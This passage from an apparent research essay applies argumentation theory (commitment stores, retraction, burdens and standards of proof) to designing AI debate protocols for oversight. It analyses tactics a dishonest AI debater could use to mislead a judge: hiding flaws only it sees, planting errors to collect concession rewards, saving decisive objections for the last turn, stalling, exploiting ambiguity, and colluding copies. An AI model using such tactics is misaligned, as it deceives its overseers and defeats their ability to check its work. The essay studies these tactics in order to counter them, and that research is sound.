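Withdrawing one statement sometimes requires withdrawing another. Suppose A had also said that an automatic code checker approved every caller, and that the checker approves only code that tests for null values. Together these imply E, so A would still be committed to E after withdrawing it. Prakken reports that under Walton and Krabbe's permissive rules, a retraction succeeds only if the speaker's other commitments no longer imply the statement. A must therefore also give up one of its claims about the checker, but logic doesn't determine which. The 1985 theory leaves this choice to a "selection function", which whoever applies the theory has to supply. In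 a debate, A would presumably make the choice and keep whichever claim was more useful to it.

For oversight, the best rule is probably between the first and the third. S stays in the store but is marked as unsupported, and A must either give a new reason for S or withdraw it. The judge can then see that B's objection succeeded, and A doesn't lose merely for admitting it. A could still keep replacing one bad argument with another, so the protocol needs a limit on turns. Withdrawn reasons should also stay visible in the transcript, because repeated withdrawals give the judge grounds to be wary of A's next argument.

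### Why would a debater admit anything?

Walton and Krabbe wrote their rules for people who want to settle a disagreement. But in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies*, Walton says each participant's real goal in a debate is to persuade a third party, such as an audience or a referee. AI debate is also zero-sum, so B gains whatever A loses by conceding a point.

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge sides with A 70% of the time if the flaw in E stays hidden, 50% if A admits it and 30% if B exposes it. If B finds the flaw with probability q, A's chance of winning by keeping quiet is 0.7 − 0.4q. This is below 0.5 only when q is above one half, so A does better by admitting the flaw only if B will probably find it anyway. A therefore has the least reason to admit flaws that only A can see, which are the ones an overseer most needs to hear about.

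The forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* discusses a protocol in which one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides. In a comment on the post, the debater and researcher Ethan Elasky similarly wrote that conceding makes no sense in this protocol without some reward for it.

A system can discourage concessions even when its rules permit them, as PERSUASIO does. In one version, language models drafted possible concessions and retractions along with other replies, and another model chose the most persuasive sentences, using a prompt that ranked conceding and retracting below every other move. Robinson and colleagues also let each model judge whether it had made a losing concession or retraction, and they warn that some models may be more willing than others to admit defeat. A model that was reluctant to admit defeat could therefore rank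 well without arguing well.

### No penalty for early retraction

One remedy is to let debaters withdraw statements early without penalty, by instructing the judge not to hold the withdrawal against them. An admission would then hurt A's chances of winning less, but it could still hurt them, since A's case may really be weaker without E. In the invented example, this rule might raise A's chances after an admission from 50% to 60%, and A would then admit the flaw if B had more than a one-in-four chance of finding it.

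A could abuse the amnesty by making twenty claims at the start and withdrawing whichever ones B attacks. This would waste B's turns and show A where its case was weak. The amnesty should therefore cover only statements that B has not yet challenged. After a challenge, A could still retract, but with the usual penalty.

Even a complete amnesty may not produce many corrections, because a model can fail to notice its own mistakes. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this outside a debate. They asked a model to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, put one of its own wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, into its reply, and let it continue. They used only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately about the person's birthplace or occupation. The three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, took back 1.5% to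 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the question set.

Yang and Jia then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model took its answer to be correct while writing it. The probe predicted retractions much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When they altered the internal activity so that the model treated its answer as wrong, it retracted more than 70% of the time, and the opposite change nearly eliminated retractions. This suggests that the models weren't hiding mistakes they had noticed. Training on examples of good retractions helped. The models were small, and the study left out reasoning models, which often take things back while they think, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment suggests that a pointed question, such as "Where was she born?", can help a model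 notice a mistake, whereas an amnesty only makes it easier to admit one it has already noticed.

### A penalty only for exposed contradictions

Another remedy lets A correct itself at any time but penalises it if B exposes a contradiction first. If exposure cut A's chance of winning to 10% instead of 30%, A would do better to admit the flaw whenever q was above one third. The penalty also gives B a reason to look for contradictions.

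Unfortunately, it also gives B a reason to wait until the last turn to point out the contradiction, because doing so earlier gives A time to repair its case. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* reports that critics trained in a recent research project also held back their most valuable criticism until the end. American policy debate, a competitive format for students, deals with this by banning new arguments from the final speeches. Elasky suggests a stricter rule, under which a debater must make an argument in its first speech or in direct response to something new. Another option, which Elasky takes from OpenAI's 2019 work, is to let a debater give up some of its reward in exchange for another round, which A could use to answer a last-minute accusation.

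A more basic problem is that honest debaters also contradict themselves, through careless wording or real mistakes. If the penalty is severe, everyone is safest saying as little as possible that could conflict with anything else. "The callers generally handle missing data" is much harder to contradict than "every caller checks for null values", but much less useful to a judge. Removing the penalty for anyone who retracts when caught would avoid this, but then A could keep quiet about every flaw until B found it. At most, it seems reasonable to impose a moderate penalty for specific, important contradictions. Such a penalty still does nothing about false statements that are consistent with the rest of the record.

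### Payment for concessions

The remaining remedy is to reward concessions. In the example, a reward worth slightly more than 20 percentage points would make A admit the flaw even if B had no chance of finding it. With the same numbers, neither of the other remedies would do this.

But A could then earn money by planting errors. It could misstate the number of callers, correct itself a turn later and collect the payment without weakening its case. To prevent this, the payment would have to depend on how much the conceded point mattered to A's case, and a judge who could reliably assess that would hardly need the debate.

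If A's reward for conceding a point comes out of B's score, the game stays zero-sum, but B has a reason to avoid questions that might lead A to admit something. If the reward comes from outside the game, the game is no longer zero-sum, and two copies of the same model could learn to trade harmless concessions. In the same discussion, the researcher David Africa warns that extra roles and rules can make debate harder to analyse and may weaken the benefits of training a model against itself.

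Africa also finds that AI debaters already tend to agree too readily. Rewarding such a model for conceding could teach it to give up true statements, as some models already do under pressure. The reward is easiest to justify where the judge can check that the concession is correct. If A admits that f doesn't check for null values, the judge can read f to confirm it. But if A admits that its whole approach to the problem was mistaken, the judge may not be able to tell whether A is being honest or merely agreeable.

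## Who must prove what, and to what standard?

Suppose now that f comes from another company as compiled code. A maintains that every caller checks for null values, B maintains that f doesn't, and neither can work out whether it does. Rewarding concessions won't help, because neither side knows that it is wrong. The commitment stores show where the two disagree, but the judge also needs to know who loses if they can't settle the question. Lawyers call the rules for this burdens of proof.

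### Three burdens

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three duties that lawyers often confuse. Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, define each by asking who loses:

- The burden of persuasion lies on the party who loses if the evidence on a statement is still balanced at the end.
- The burden of production lies on the party who loses if nobody offers any evidence for the statement.
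- The tactical burden lies on the party who would probably lose if the exchange stopped now.

In a murder trial, the prosecution has to produce evidence of an intentional killing and persuade the court of it. If the accused pleads self-defence, the defence has the burden of production, which means it must offer some evidence, such as a witness who saw the victim holding a knife, or the judge will rule against it on that point. Once the defence has offered such evidence, the prosecution has to persuade the court that the accused did not act in self-defence.

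The tactical burden moves much more often. The evidence of the knife shifts it to the prosecution, which calls a witness to say that the accused had time to run away. The defence now risks losing, so it shows that the witness was a friend of the victim, and the prosecution has to find other evidence. Some legal writers say that the burden of production also shifts like this. Prakken and Sartor think they are confusing the two burdens, since a party who has met the burden of production doesn't have to meet it again.

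For some defences in civil courts, the defendant must both produce evidence and persuade the court. A woman who says she was insane when she accepted a contract loses if the evidence is balanced, whereas an accused killer with equally balanced evidence of self-defence is acquitted.

A dialogue game can fix the burdens of persuasion and production by rule before anyone speaks, but the tactical burden depends on the moves the parties make. In Prakken's framework, which determines a current winner after every move, it falls on whoever is losing. When a judge decides the outcome, the parties can only estimate who is losing, because they don't yet know how the judge will weigh their arguments. If the burden of persuasion lies on A, A has to remove the judge's doubts about the patch, while B only has to create some.

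### Asserting, conceding and asking why

A party normally has to defend what it asserts if challenged, but not what it merely concedes. Under the common effect rules that Prakken lists, however, claiming and conceding change the speaker's commitment store in the same way. The store would show that A is committed to "f is a caller" but not whether A must argue for it. A designer therefore has to record the duty to defend separately, as Walton and Krabbe do by keeping assertions and concessions in different stores.

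*Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) quotes the rule that a party whose assertion is challenged must give at least one argument for it in the next move. Hamblin's rule is weaker because it allows three answers to "why?": giving a reason together with the conditional that links it to the claim, declaring no commitment to the claim, or repeating the claim. A party could therefore answer "Why does every caller check?" with "Every caller checks."

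Asking "why?" doesn't oblige the asker to prove anything. B would have to support a claim that f doesn't check, but it can ask why anyone should think f checks without taking on that burden.

Walton gives an example in which it matters whether someone denies a claim or only doubts it. Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's rake, and Dana says that he didn't. Alfred reports that Mary saw Bob take it, and Dana replies that Mary has lied before. Instead of defending Mary, Alfred asks Dana why she thinks Bob didn't steal the rake. Some would call this a fallacy, because Alfred is trying to shift a burden of proof that he hasn't met. It also backfires, because Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale. Dana did owe Alfred an answer eventually, because she had asserted that Bob was innocent. If she had only expressed doubt, she could have told Alfred to return to defending Mary's testimony.

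A cautious critic will therefore prefer questions to claims, and could keep asking them forever. Suppose A defends its claim that the callers check by saying that an automatic code checker approved them. B can ask why A trusts the checker, then why A trusts the people who tested it. Hamblin considered two optional rules that would limit this. One allows "why S?" only when the hearer is committed to S and the asker is not, so B could not question anything it had conceded. The other requires every reason to consist of statements that both sides already accept. Hamblin thought this second rule was unnecessarily strong. It would stop A from citing a test result that B hadn't yet accepted. Neither rule helps A if B concedes nothing.

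Another approach exempts some claims from challenge. Brandom gives "I have ten fingers" as an example of a claim that needs no defence. A protocol designer could exempt anything the judge can confirm by looking, such as the text of a log.

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) assigns the burden of proof separately for each premise. The person who gives an argument must support its ordinary premises even if nobody questions them, while assumptions hold until somebody does. An exception would defeat the argument, but the other side has to produce evidence that it applies.

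Suppose A cites a security expert who says that f checks for null values. The ordinary premises are that the person is an expert and said this. A also assumes that the expert based the opinion on evidence, and B can make A defend that assumption just by asking. But B needs evidence to say that the expert is unreliable, because B can more easily find one past mistake than A can prove that there were none. Gordon and colleagues follow the general principle of giving the burden of production to the party with better access to the evidence.

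Their model also lets a third party, such as a judge, accept or reject a statement during the dialogue, and later arguments can rely on that decision. B's questions would thus end when they reached something B had conceded, something the judge had accepted, or an exception for which B had no evidence. A fixed limit on the number of questions would also end them, but B could then use all its questions on trivial points, or A could stall until B had none left.

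### How strong must the support be?

In the Carneades model, a statement is acceptable if it meets the standard of proof assigned to it. Gordon and colleagues call an argument "defensible" if all its premises hold, and define three standards:

- Scintilla of evidence: at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- Best argument: some defensible argument for the statement has priority over every defensible argument against it.
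- Dialectical validity: at least one defensible argument supports the statement, and no defensible argument opposes it.

A statement that meets the best-argument standard also meets the scintilla standard, and one that meets the dialectical validity standard meets both others. The priorities come from ranking the arguments, without assigning them numbers. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that these standards match the ones courts use.

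Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, model legal standards more closely by having the audience, here the judge, give each argument a weight between 0 and 1. The "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which civil courts use, requires the strongest argument for a statement to outweigh the strongest one against it. This is the same as the best-argument standard if the weights are used to rank the arguments. The two higher legal standards add thresholds, which must be set in the rules of each dialogue.

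Suppose A has two arguments that the patch is safe: it passed its tests (weight 0.7), and the automatic checker approved it (0.6). B has one argument against: a similar patch crashed the program last year (0.5). The premises of all three arguments hold. The weights and the thresholds in the table are invented for illustration.

| Standard | What A needs | With these weights | Has A proved the patch safe? |
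|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | One argument for | A has two | Yes |
| Best argument, or preponderance | Strongest argument for outweighs strongest against | 0.7 against 0.5 | Yes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, a strongest argument above 0.6, and a lead of more than 0.3 | The lead is only 0.2 | No |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence, and no opposing argument of 0.4 or more | The lead is too small, and B's argument weighs 0.5 | No |
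| Dialectical validity | One argument for and none against | B's argument still stands | No |

The scintilla standard is so low that B has also met it for the claim that the patch is *unsafe*. It makes sense only as a test of whether an issue deserves discussion, and Gordon and Walton use it for the burden of production.

If A showed that last year's patch was not very similar, the judge might lower the weight of B's argument to 0.35. A would then meet both of the higher legal standards, but not dialectical validity, because B's argument would still be defensible. Dialectical validity can also be too easy to meet. If B had no argument, A could meet it with a single argument of weight 0.1, so it is a poor standard for an oversight protocol in which the critic may miss things.

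Only the strongest argument on each side counts, so A gains nothing by adding ten more arguments of weight 0.6. This helps against a debater who tries to overwhelm the judge. Gordon and Walton refuse to add up weights because arguments are rarely independent. Two witnesses who agree usually make a stronger case than one, but not if they belong to a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when lying. A judge who thinks two arguments reinforce each other can treat them as one argument and give it a new weight.

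Gordon and Walton reject interpreting the weights as probabilities because people usually argue about facts when they lack the statistics to calculate a probability. In AI oversight, this leaves a weak judge to choose the numbers. If a fluent but empty argument persuades the judge to assign a weight of 0.9, the standard will be met even though the number has no good basis.

### Who wins if f stays open?

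In Irving and colleagues' debate format, the judge picks the better of two answers. In other formats, including the propose-and-critique training discussed later, the judge accepts or rejects a single proposal. Suppose the whole dispute about the patch depends on f, and the judge gives A's and B's best arguments about f a weight of 0.4 each.

| The judge's task | Who has the burden of persuasion? | Result if f stays open |
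|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of "safe" and "unsafe" | Neither side | The standard picks no winner, so the judge needs a tie-break |
| Accept or reject the patch | A must show that it is safe | The judge rejects it and A loses |
| Accept or reject the patch | B must show that it is unsafe | The judge accepts it and B loses |
| Accept, reject or give no verdict | Each side must prove its own claim | No verdict, and nobody wins |

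A judge who must pick one of two answers may break a tie on a hunch or because one side sounds more confident. In an accept-or-reject decision, the side with the burden of persuasion loses a tie. Under the preponderance standard, the two formats differ only when there is an exact tie. If the judge gave A's argument 0.4 and B's 0.35, A would win in both formats. Under the clear and convincing standard, A would still win the comparison but could not get the patch accepted, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.6. The comparison shows only which side has more support, and both may have very little.

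A debate can also implicitly place the burden of proof on one side. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that in classic debate protocols, a debater who can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument loses. The critic therefore carries the burden, which favours a dishonest debater whose argument is too large for either side to check. The newer protocol in their sketch gives no answer to some questions of this kind. This avoids a false answer, but the protocol isn't much use if it often gives no answer.

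"Not proved" is also different from "false". Prakken and Sartor call a statement justified if its supporting argument survives every attack, overruled if all the arguments for it fail, and defensible if the conflict is unresolved. A judge who rejects the patch because of f should record f's safety as unresolved, so that nobody later cites the rejection as evidence that f is broken.

### Should the AI that proposes something have to prove it?

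There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on A. It wrote the patch and usually knows most about it, so the burden would fall on A under the principle about access to evidence. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar burden for developers, who would have to defend four claims to show that an AI system is safe to use.

How much harm each kind of error does also matters. Imagine 100 patches that all depend on an unanswerable question like the one about f, and suppose 90 of them are safe. If accepting a safe patch does 1 unit of good and accepting an unsafe one does 20 units of harm, accepting them all does a net 110 units of harm, and rejecting them all does none. If an unsafe patch does only 5 units of harm, accepting them all does a net 40 units of good. Rejecting by default is better here only when an unsafe patch does more than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. Rejecting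 a patch can also do harm, for example if attackers are already exploiting the bug it would fix.

The standard of proof should depend on the action. Buhl and colleagues imagine debates about whether each step an AI research agent takes is the right next one. They confine the agent to a setting where a few mistakes do little damage. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for every step in that setting would stop most of the work, but requiring it before the agent's code leaves the setting might be sensible.

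The main objection is that an honest A may be unable to meet the burden of proof. The patch may be safe, but A can't read f any better than B can. If A loses whenever it admits this, training may teach it to feign certainty, or to propose only trivial changes that are easy to prove safe. B can also win by asking questions that nobody can answer.

Splitting the burdens, as criminal courts do for self-defence, would help. B would have to produce some evidence that f fails, such as a crash report, before A had to prove that it doesn't. But this would be a mistake if A could inspect f and B could not, because B might have no way to get the evidence. A can also propose something it can prove, such as changing the patch so that it never sends f a null value, or switching f off until the company that wrote it answers.

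A designer could also reject the patch without penalising A, but a neutral result appeals to a debater who is losing. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and no verdict 0.5, any debater with less than an even chance of winning does better by creating a question that nobody can settle. Lowering the value of "no verdict" to 0.2 would give fewer debaters that incentive, but it would punish honest debaters more when a question really can't be answered.

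The parties may disagree about who has the burden of proof. *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (Prakken, Reed and Walton, 2005) extends a dialogue game so that players can argue about whether the burden has shifted. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), each AI agent has an assigned philosophical outlook that influences where it thinks the burden lies, so two agents could disagree about it from the start. Such disagreement may be useful for exploring a philosophical question. In oversight, arguing about the burden would give a dishonest debater another way to avoid talking about f, so the designer should assign the burdens before the debate starts.

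## Can an AI debate be written out as a dialogue game?

A debate needs rules beyond those that assign the burdens of proof. Barnes and colleagues wrote the most explicit rules so far for AI debate after their early debaters kept evading questions, and published them in 2020. They wanted a judge to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The rules fit the five parts of a dialogue game quite well, except that most of the effect rules are either missing or hidden in the judge's instructions.

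### The OpenAI rules in five parts

A round starts with a claim from one debater and an objection to it from the other. The judge will eventually have to decide whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. The round then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four supporting claims. Each argument, together with the claim or objection it supports, can be at most 250 characters long, or roughly 40 words.
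2. Both simultaneously object to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. They can attack a particular claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater cedes or challenges every objection to its own argument.
4. If either debater has challenged an objection, a new round begins about one such objection and the claim it attacks.

These steps cover the moves and the rules for replying to them. Here, a debater who challenges an objection denies it, rather than asking "why?", which is what logicians mean by the term. The challenge starts a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

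The debaters write simultaneously because Barnes and colleagues worried that moving first or last could give one side an advantage. Both debaters must also build a case of their own, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a compelling dishonest case.

The debate ends when the debaters have ceded every objection or reached a depth limit, which falls by one each round. The judge then decides who won the last round, using the earlier rounds only for context, and this verdict settles the debate.

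The only explicit effect rule is that an objection a debater cedes becomes part of that debater's argument. Debaters have no move for withdrawing a claim. If A says that every caller checks for null values and then cedes the objection that the caller f doesn't, A's argument contains both statements, and the judge has to work out which parts of the argument still hold.

The judge's instructions supply the other effect rules. The judge should accept any claim on which both debaters agree, and should rule against a debater if there is compelling evidence that it has lied. If the debate ends early because the debaters ceded every objection, the judge should assume that there was no obvious and convincing objection to anything else. Silence therefore counts as a kind of acceptance, as it does in Hamblin's system H, but it changes what the judge assumes and adds nothing to the silent party's store.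 It is also harder to abuse than in H, because each argument has at most four claims, so a debater can't hide one among many while its opponent is busy with the rest.

### Counting primes under these rules

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims nine. The disputed totals at each level of the table come from their example, and the other supporting claims are invented to fit. Each debater's commitments accumulate from one round to the next.

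| Round | Dishonest debater commits to | Honest debater commits to | Dispute that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20: 5 up to 10, and 4 between 10 and 20 | 8 primes up to 20: 4 up to 10, and 4 between 10 and 20 | How many up to 10? |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10: 3 up to 5, and 2 between 5 and 10 | 4 primes up to 10: 3 up to 5, and 1 between 5 and 10 | How many between 5 and 10? |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 1 prime between 5 and 10 | The judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |

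The judge finds only 7, and the honest debater wins. The dishonest debater would still have lost if all its supporting claims had been true, because 4 and 4 don't add up to 9 and the honest debater would have objected to the sum. When a total is false, either one of the parts is false or the parts don't add up to it, and each round leaves the dishonest debater less room to hide the error.

The dishonest debater's only remaining defense is the ambiguity of the word "between". If "between 5 and 10" includes both ends, the range does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but then the argument has counted 5 twice. The rules let the honest debater ask an earlier copy of its opponent what "between" means. The copy answers that it means above 5 and up to 10, so the only prime in the range is 7 and the claim of two primes is false.

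The commitments also show that the verdict settles the original question about primes. Both debaters accept that there are three primes up to 5 and four between 10 and 20, so the judge's finding of one prime between 5 and 10 brings the total to eight. In the dispute about the patch, the verdict on f doesn't settle the original question, because the patch could be safe even if f doesn't check for null values. Under the OpenAI rules A would lose anyway, because it chose to argue over f. A commitment store would at least let the judge record that A has lost the debate without recording that the patch is unsafe.

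The prime debate needs two new rounds, so its depth limit has to be at least two, and larger questions need more rounds. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues already contained a version of this game, in which Alice gives the counts and Bob points to the half of the range where she is lying. It would take about 20 halvings to get from a million numbers to a single one for the judge to check. With a depth limit of two, the judge would still have to check a quarter of a million numbers.

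### Ceding a point and agreeing with it

A debater decides whether to cede an objection based on its chances of winning, so an honest debater will sometimes cede an objection that is false. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when its opponent raises a false objection to a minor claim. If it challenges the objection, that point will decide the debate, and it has an 85% chance of persuading the judge. If it cedes, the judge will think slightly less of its case, but its chance of winning only falls to 88%, so it does better to cede. The dishonest debater gains from raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success.

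Barnes and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that ceded objections are probably valid, though they say they are fairly sure this instruction is wrong. A dialogue game avoids part of the problem by keeping concessions separate from assertions. The judge can hold a debater to a concession for the rest of the debate, but the overseer need not treat it as fact afterwards.

The rule for choosing the next topic also has a gap. When the debaters had challenged several objections, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest one choose among them, as a deliberately severe test. An overseer can't copy this, because it doesn't know which debater is dishonest. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano considered choosing a debater at random to pick the topic, but a dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever it was chosen and prolong the debate indefinitely. They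 instead required debaters to give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, it picks the topic, and if both are, one of them is chosen at random to pick it.

### Two other formats

The free-form debate of 2018 needs far fewer rules. It limits the number of statements and lets both debaters give the same answer, but otherwise relies on an instruction to the judge, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

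In this format, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw in the other side's case, however many arguments that side has given. Competitive debaters, by contrast, lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues want debaters to go straight to the most contentious point of an argument that may be too large to read. They admit that judges may find this unnatural. For example, a judge who learns that one of a debater's two points was misleading may still believe the other, more moving one.

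The single-flaw rule also works badly when a case combines several pieces of weak evidence, since each piece is easy to attack. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater has overstated it. The judge then needs a way to score confidence. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true. A debater who puts the figure at 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98 times out of 100. They therefore score debaters with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The exaggerator's average penalty is then about 0.18, against 0.10 for the honest debater.

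Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment that bears on commitment. An honest program and a lying one argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing four or six pixels in total to a judge, which was an image classifier. In one version, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Honest program's wins | Liar not committed | Liar committed |
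|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, honest program moves first | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 pixels, liar moves first | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, honest program moves first | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 pixels, liar moves first | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Commitment helped the honest program in every case. It also reduced the advantage of moving last, from 17 percentage points to 3 with four pixels and from 14 to 3 with six. Some of the gain may have come from the judge's task being easier, since it chose between two digits with commitment and among ten without it. The programs revealed real pixels and used no language, so neither could reinterpret its earlier moves.

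*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 forum post by a former competitor, proposes American policy debate as a model. As the post describes it, two teams of two give eight speeches. The first four, called constructives, last eight minutes each in high schools, and each is followed by three minutes of cross-examination. The last four, called rebuttals, last five minutes each and may not contain new arguments. The affirmative team has to prove its proposition but gets the last word, so the order of the teams flips before the rebuttals. This leaves the affirmative five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of opposing speeches.

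| | Free-form debate (2018) | OpenAI rules (2020) | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | The opening answer binds; nobody keeps a separate record | Claims and ceded objections stay in the transcript; the judge accepts what both sides agree on | Each team keeps to its side; no rule lists its commitments |
| Retraction | A debater that switches arguments loses | No move for it, but a debater can cede an objection and carry on | No specific rule |
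| Burden | Neither side has one by rule; one exposed flaw can be enough to lose | Both sides must support their positions; a debater that challenges an objection stakes the debate on it | The affirmative must prove its proposition |
| Relevance | One line of argument | One challenged objection at a time | No new arguments in rebuttals |
| Left to the judge | Which side was more truthful and useful | Whether the last objection is a good one, and whether anyone lied | Which arguments are new, and how to weigh the rest |

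The formats also differ in how much of a case the judge hears. Many policy debaters read at about 300 words a minute, so an eight-minute speech can contain 2,400 words. Under the OpenAI rules, a debater has about 40 words per argument and leaves most of its case unstated unless the other side asks for it.

### A debate with commitment stores

The following specification combines parts of all three formats with commitment stores. A proposes the patch and B opposes it. Before they start, the designer fixes the number of rounds, the standard of proof and a context of facts that both sides must accept. A has the burden of persuading the judge that the patch is safe, and B must produce some evidence for each objection.

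| Move | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Claim something, with up to four reasons | The claim and the reasons enter the speaker's store as assertions, with links between them |
| Ask "why?" about an assertion | The assertion has an open challenge |
| Object to an assertion or a link | The objection enters the objector's store as an assertion and awaits an answer |
| Ask a yes-or-no question | The question awaits an answer |
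| Concede | The statement enters the speaker's store as a concession; if it was an objection, the speaker also withdraws whatever it attacked |
| Withdraw an assertion | It stays visible but no longer counts; anything that rested only on it now has an open "why?" |
| Contest an objection | The next round deals only with this objection |

The remaining rules govern turns, the ending and the outcome:

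1. A opens and closes the debate. Turns have a length limit, and each can raise at most three challenges, objections or questions, including no more than one question.
2. The other side must answer each of these in its next turn. A debater that ignores a "why?" or an objection loses the assertion or link at issue, as if it had withdrawn it. A debater that ignores a question may not rely on either answer later.
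3. A debater that finds a question unclear must state how it understands the question and answer it on that reading.
4. Challenges and objections must concern the other side's latest turn. To go back to something older, a debater pays the other side a fixed part of its score, and the debate gains a round.
5. If a debater contests several objections, chance picks one. Neither side may withdraw the statements that the new round takes for granted until the round is over.
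6. In its closing turn, A can rely only on the context, on statements B has accepted and on facts the judge can check directly.
7. A loses if it has withdrawn its main claim or if that claim still has an open "why?" at the end. Otherwise the judge decides the last contested objection, and the debate goes with it. If nobody contested anything, the judge applies the standard of proof to the arguments that remain.

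Suppose B objects that f doesn't check for null values and cites a crash report. If A concedes, it withdraws "every caller checks" and must answer a new "why?" about "the patch is safe". It can then argue that the patched code never returns a null value. If A contests the objection, the debate narrows to f, and A loses the debate if it is wrong. A therefore has some reason to concede an error that B has found, but the rules still give it no reason to volunteer one that B has missed.

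If the debaters labelled their own moves, software could enforce the limits and list the unanswered items. The judge would have to decide whether a reply answers the question and whether two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

### Stalling

When the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate pretended not to understand the question, it suggested one reading, that the overall density stayed constant. Under rule 3, it would have had to say in the same turn whether the water level changed on that reading. It could still have asked its own question, but only after answering. A debater might choose an absurd reading to avoid the point, but the absurd reading would then be on the record for the judge to see.

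B can still stall by repeatedly asking "why?" until the rounds run out, unless A reaches a reason the judge can check. Under these rules, an honest A that knows something only from long experience may lose, even against a more patient questioner. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being confident of answers they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step.

A thought experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests another protection against stalling. Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at Lemma 23.8. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Alice can't then reject the theorem and whatever Bob cites to support it, because she said the first mistake was in the lemma. For long arguments about code, the designer could similarly require B to name the first faulty step and thereby accept the steps before it.

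### Ignored questions

Suppose B asks A why every caller checks, and A talks about the patch's speed instead. By rule 2, A loses the claim that every caller checks. Neither side gains a commitment from A's silence, so nobody can win by flooding the other side with claims.

A yes-or-no question needs a different penalty, because A may not yet have an assertion to lose. If B asks whether f is a caller and A doesn't reply, A can't later argue that f isn't one. Barnes and colleagues propose a similar rule for evasive answers, under which a debater that won't say whether a claim is true can't use the claim in its own argument.

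These rules guarantee a reply but not a good one. A could answer "Why does every caller check?" with "The developers follow good practice." B can object that good practice doesn't guarantee a check in every function, and the judge then has to decide whether that objection is sound.

### A decisive objection in the last turn

B could know from the start that f doesn't check for null values but keep quiet until A can no longer respond properly. The OpenAI rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. Once the depth limit reaches zero, both debaters can still object, but neither can answer the other's objections before the judge decides.

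Changing the order of speakers only shifts the advantage to the other debater. Kovařík and Carey prove that in their simple game of revealing facts, a debater always does at least as well going second as going first, because the second debater chooses its last fact after seeing everything else. Rule 6 therefore limits what A can say in its closing turn. Otherwise, A could save a false reason for the end just as easily as B could save an objection.

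A policy-debate judge would ignore B's late objection if it was a new argument. This is reasonable in a student competition, where the worst result is an undeserved defeat, but much less so when the objection is true and the patch will crash the program. Rule 4 lets B raise the objection with a penalty and gives A time to answer.

To see how the incentives differ, suppose B would win 60% of the time if A had a proper chance to reply and 90% of the time if A didn't. B gets 1 point for a win and loses 0.1 for a late objection.

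| Rule for late objections | B's expected score if it objects early | B's expected score if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The judge ignores them | 0.6 | Whatever B can win without the objection |
| B pays, and A gets time to reply | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With no restriction, B waits. The ban and the penalty both encourage B to speak early, but they differ if B discovers the flaw late. If B would otherwise have a 20% chance of winning, it gains by accepting a penalty of 0.1 to raise the objection, and the judge hears about f. Under the ban, the judge has to disregard the objection. However, the penalty has to be large enough to discourage waiting. If surprise still gave B a 70% chance of winning after A's reply, a penalty of 0.1 would leave B with nothing to lose by waiting.

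The designer can also check whether late statements change the judge's mind by asking the judge's opinion after different statements, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If the last statement regularly reverses that opinion, the debates are ending too soon or the debaters are saving their best points.

### What debate researchers say about human formats

Commenting on a post that proposed borrowing from policy debate, two researchers with experience of competitive debate doubted that AI designers should copy such formats. Both thought human debate was more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. Ethan Elasky wrote that the most competitive formats have degenerated and now have almost no rules beyond the two sides, the speech times and a topic announced in advance, which debaters often don't discuss. David Africa described competitors who misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" or talk very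 fast because judges reward it.

The objection is strongest against rules that depend on the judge. If judges are lenient about what counts as a new argument, debaters will learn to disguise new arguments as old ones. Software can enforce a length limit strictly, but debaters can still exploit the limit, as the speed readers do with their eight minutes. The post's author wondered whether AI debaters under a similar limit would develop a compressed language. Under the specification above, they might learn to pack several claims into one sentence to get around the limit of four reasons.

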